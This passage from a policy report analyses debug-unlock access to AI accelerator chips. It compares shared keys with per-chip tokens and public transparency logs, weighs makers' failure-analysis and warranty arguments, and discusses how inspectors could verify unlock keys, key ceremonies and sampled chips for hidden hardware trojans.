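If one key unlocks all 100,000 chips, the service centers need access to it eight times a day, and anyone who copies it can unlock every chip. Misuse is also hard to notice. An employee who unlocked one extra chip each working day would unlock 250 in a year, and without a record of unlocks, nobody outside the maker would know.

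A separate token for each chip greatly reduces the harm from a careless repair shop, because a leaked token opens only one chip, which is already out of service. But the maker has to keep the other tokens somewhere. At 32 bytes each, all 100,000 take up 3.2 megabytes, which a thief could carry out on a memory stick. The maker could instead calculate each token from one master secret inside a hardware security module, but then the fleet depends on a single secret again. Limiting the module's output would help. If the module issued at most 20 tokens a day, an intruder who could use it but not copy its secret would need almost 14 years to open the whole fleet.

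A public log would keep unlocks from being secret. After attackers obtained false certificates for well-known websites in 2011, browser makers began to require that every certificate appear in public logs, where the site's real owner can notice one he didn't request. For chips, each unlock message would include a signed receipt from the log, and the chip would refuse a message without one. The chip itself has to make this check, because if logging were left to the maker, someone who stole the unlock key could use it without logging anything.

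Readers need to be able to check that nobody has removed or changed an entry in the log. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash covers the whole log. Five years of returns would produce 10,000 entries. Proving that one of them is in the log takes 14 hashes, because 14 rounds of pairing can cover up to 16,384 (2^14) entries. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 448 bytes. Readers also have to compare the top hash with each other, in case the operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

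Thirty illegitimate unlocks wouldn't stand out in a count of the entries, because chance alone would typically move the yearly number of returns by about 45 in either direction. Owners could detect them by checking the device numbers in the entries for chips that never left their buildings.

An owner who is cheating won't complain about an unlock, so the regulator has to compare the log with the repair center's receipts. It should also remove every unlocked chip from its list of trusted devices. This has no downside for a chip like OpenTitan's, which gets different keys when it enters the return state and never goes back into service. A temporary unlock of the kind Caliptra allows is harder to handle, because the chip returns to service and someone has to decide whether to trust it.

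| What goes wrong | One shared key, no log | Per-chip tokens and a log that chips check |
|---|---|---|
| A repair shop leaks the secret it used | 100,000 chips exposed | 1 chip exposed |
| A thief copies the maker's central secret | 100,000 chips exposed, with no record | 100,000 chips exposed, but each unlock appears in the log |
| An insider opens 30 extra chips | No sign | 30 device numbers with no matching return |
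| The owner opens a chip with a laser | No sign | No sign |

The second row applies only if the thief doesn't also control the log, which is a good reason for the maker not to run it. An owner might object that a public log reveals how often their chips fail. The log could publish a hash of each device number combined with a random value that only the owner and the regulator know, although competitors could still count the entries.

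A log of unlocks can improve every row except the last. An owner willing to prepare each chip for a laser attack doesn't have to request an unlock, so the log would have no record of it.

### Why makers want to keep the access

Makers have three main reasons to keep an unlock. The first is failure analysis, since a defect in one returned chip may be present in thousands of others. The second is safety, which strengthens the case for failure analysis. NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a chip that silently gives wrong answers could hurt someone, and its maker would need to find the cause quickly. The third is warranty claims, because a maker that can't examine a chip has trouble telling a manufacturing defect from damage by the customer, and may have to replace every returned chip or argue over each claim.

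Makers may get less from the access than these arguments suggest. Vendors couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of the processors Google returned. Better access would help with some of these faults, but software tests and crash records already find many defective chips without an unlock, and a maker can settle an unclear warranty claim by replacing the chip.

The need for failure analysis also doesn't justify every kind of access. It supports a one-way unlock that destroys the chip's keys, requires the chip to be in the maker's laboratory and leaves a permanent mark in its fuses. It gives much weaker support to a reusable key that opens chips still in use in a customer's data center. The best argument for such a key is that processors are expensive to discard, but a regulator might reasonably accept discarding a few more. In the fleet, discarding all 2,000 returns at $30,000 each would cost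 $60 million a year, though many would be beyond repair anyway.

Safety is the hardest argument to answer because delay could cause harm. Joint signers could agree in advance to approve urgent requests within a day. If they approve every urgent request automatically, the extra signatures still protect against a stolen key but not against a false request.

### What an inspector could check

An open design lets an inspector read what the official unlock does. For Caliptra, anyone can see how many unlock keys the chip accepts (up to eight) and what it wipes before unlocking. A chip could also include the hashes of its unlock keys in its attestation, so that a remote party could compare them with a published list. The inspector would still need the designs of the vendor's own circuits, which control what each debug signal opens. Vendors seldom publish these designs.

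Key ceremonies can show how the keyholders created a key and who can use it. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, has held ceremonies since 2010 for the key that secures the top of the naming system. It streams them online, and at least three of seven trusted outsiders have to be present to activate the equipment. A similar ceremony could create an unlock key and split it among a maker, an owner and a regulator. With eight unlocks every working day, the parties couldn't hold a ceremony for each one, so automatic systems would do the daily signing, and an inspector would have to examine those systems separately.

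A ceremony can't prove that the chip accepts no other key. For that, an inspector has to examine chips. If a maker secretly altered 1% of the fleet, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the maker altered only ten chips, meant for one important customer, the same sample would include at least one of them about 3% of the time. Looking inside a chip usually destroys it, so inspecting 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. The inspector should pick the sample after delivery, because a maker that chose the chips would choose unaltered ones.

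Inspectors may also fail to recognize an altered chip that is in their sample. A few dozen extra transistors among an H100's billions might be enough to create a hidden unlock. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that a saboteur can avoid adding any transistors by changing the doping of existing ones, which leaves the wiring and visible layout the same. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but someone has to examine the right part of the chip and know what it should look like.

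No inspection can find a copy of a key that someone made before the ceremony, or establish what a government will order a maker to do in five years. The audits allowed by the Chip Security Act avoid part of this problem, because an inspector who counts the GPUs in a data center doesn't rely on any chip's key and can notice if a GPU that reported from the building that morning is missing. These visits require staff, and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the bill to add only enough work for ten full-time employees at BIS, including writing the rules and processing license applications.
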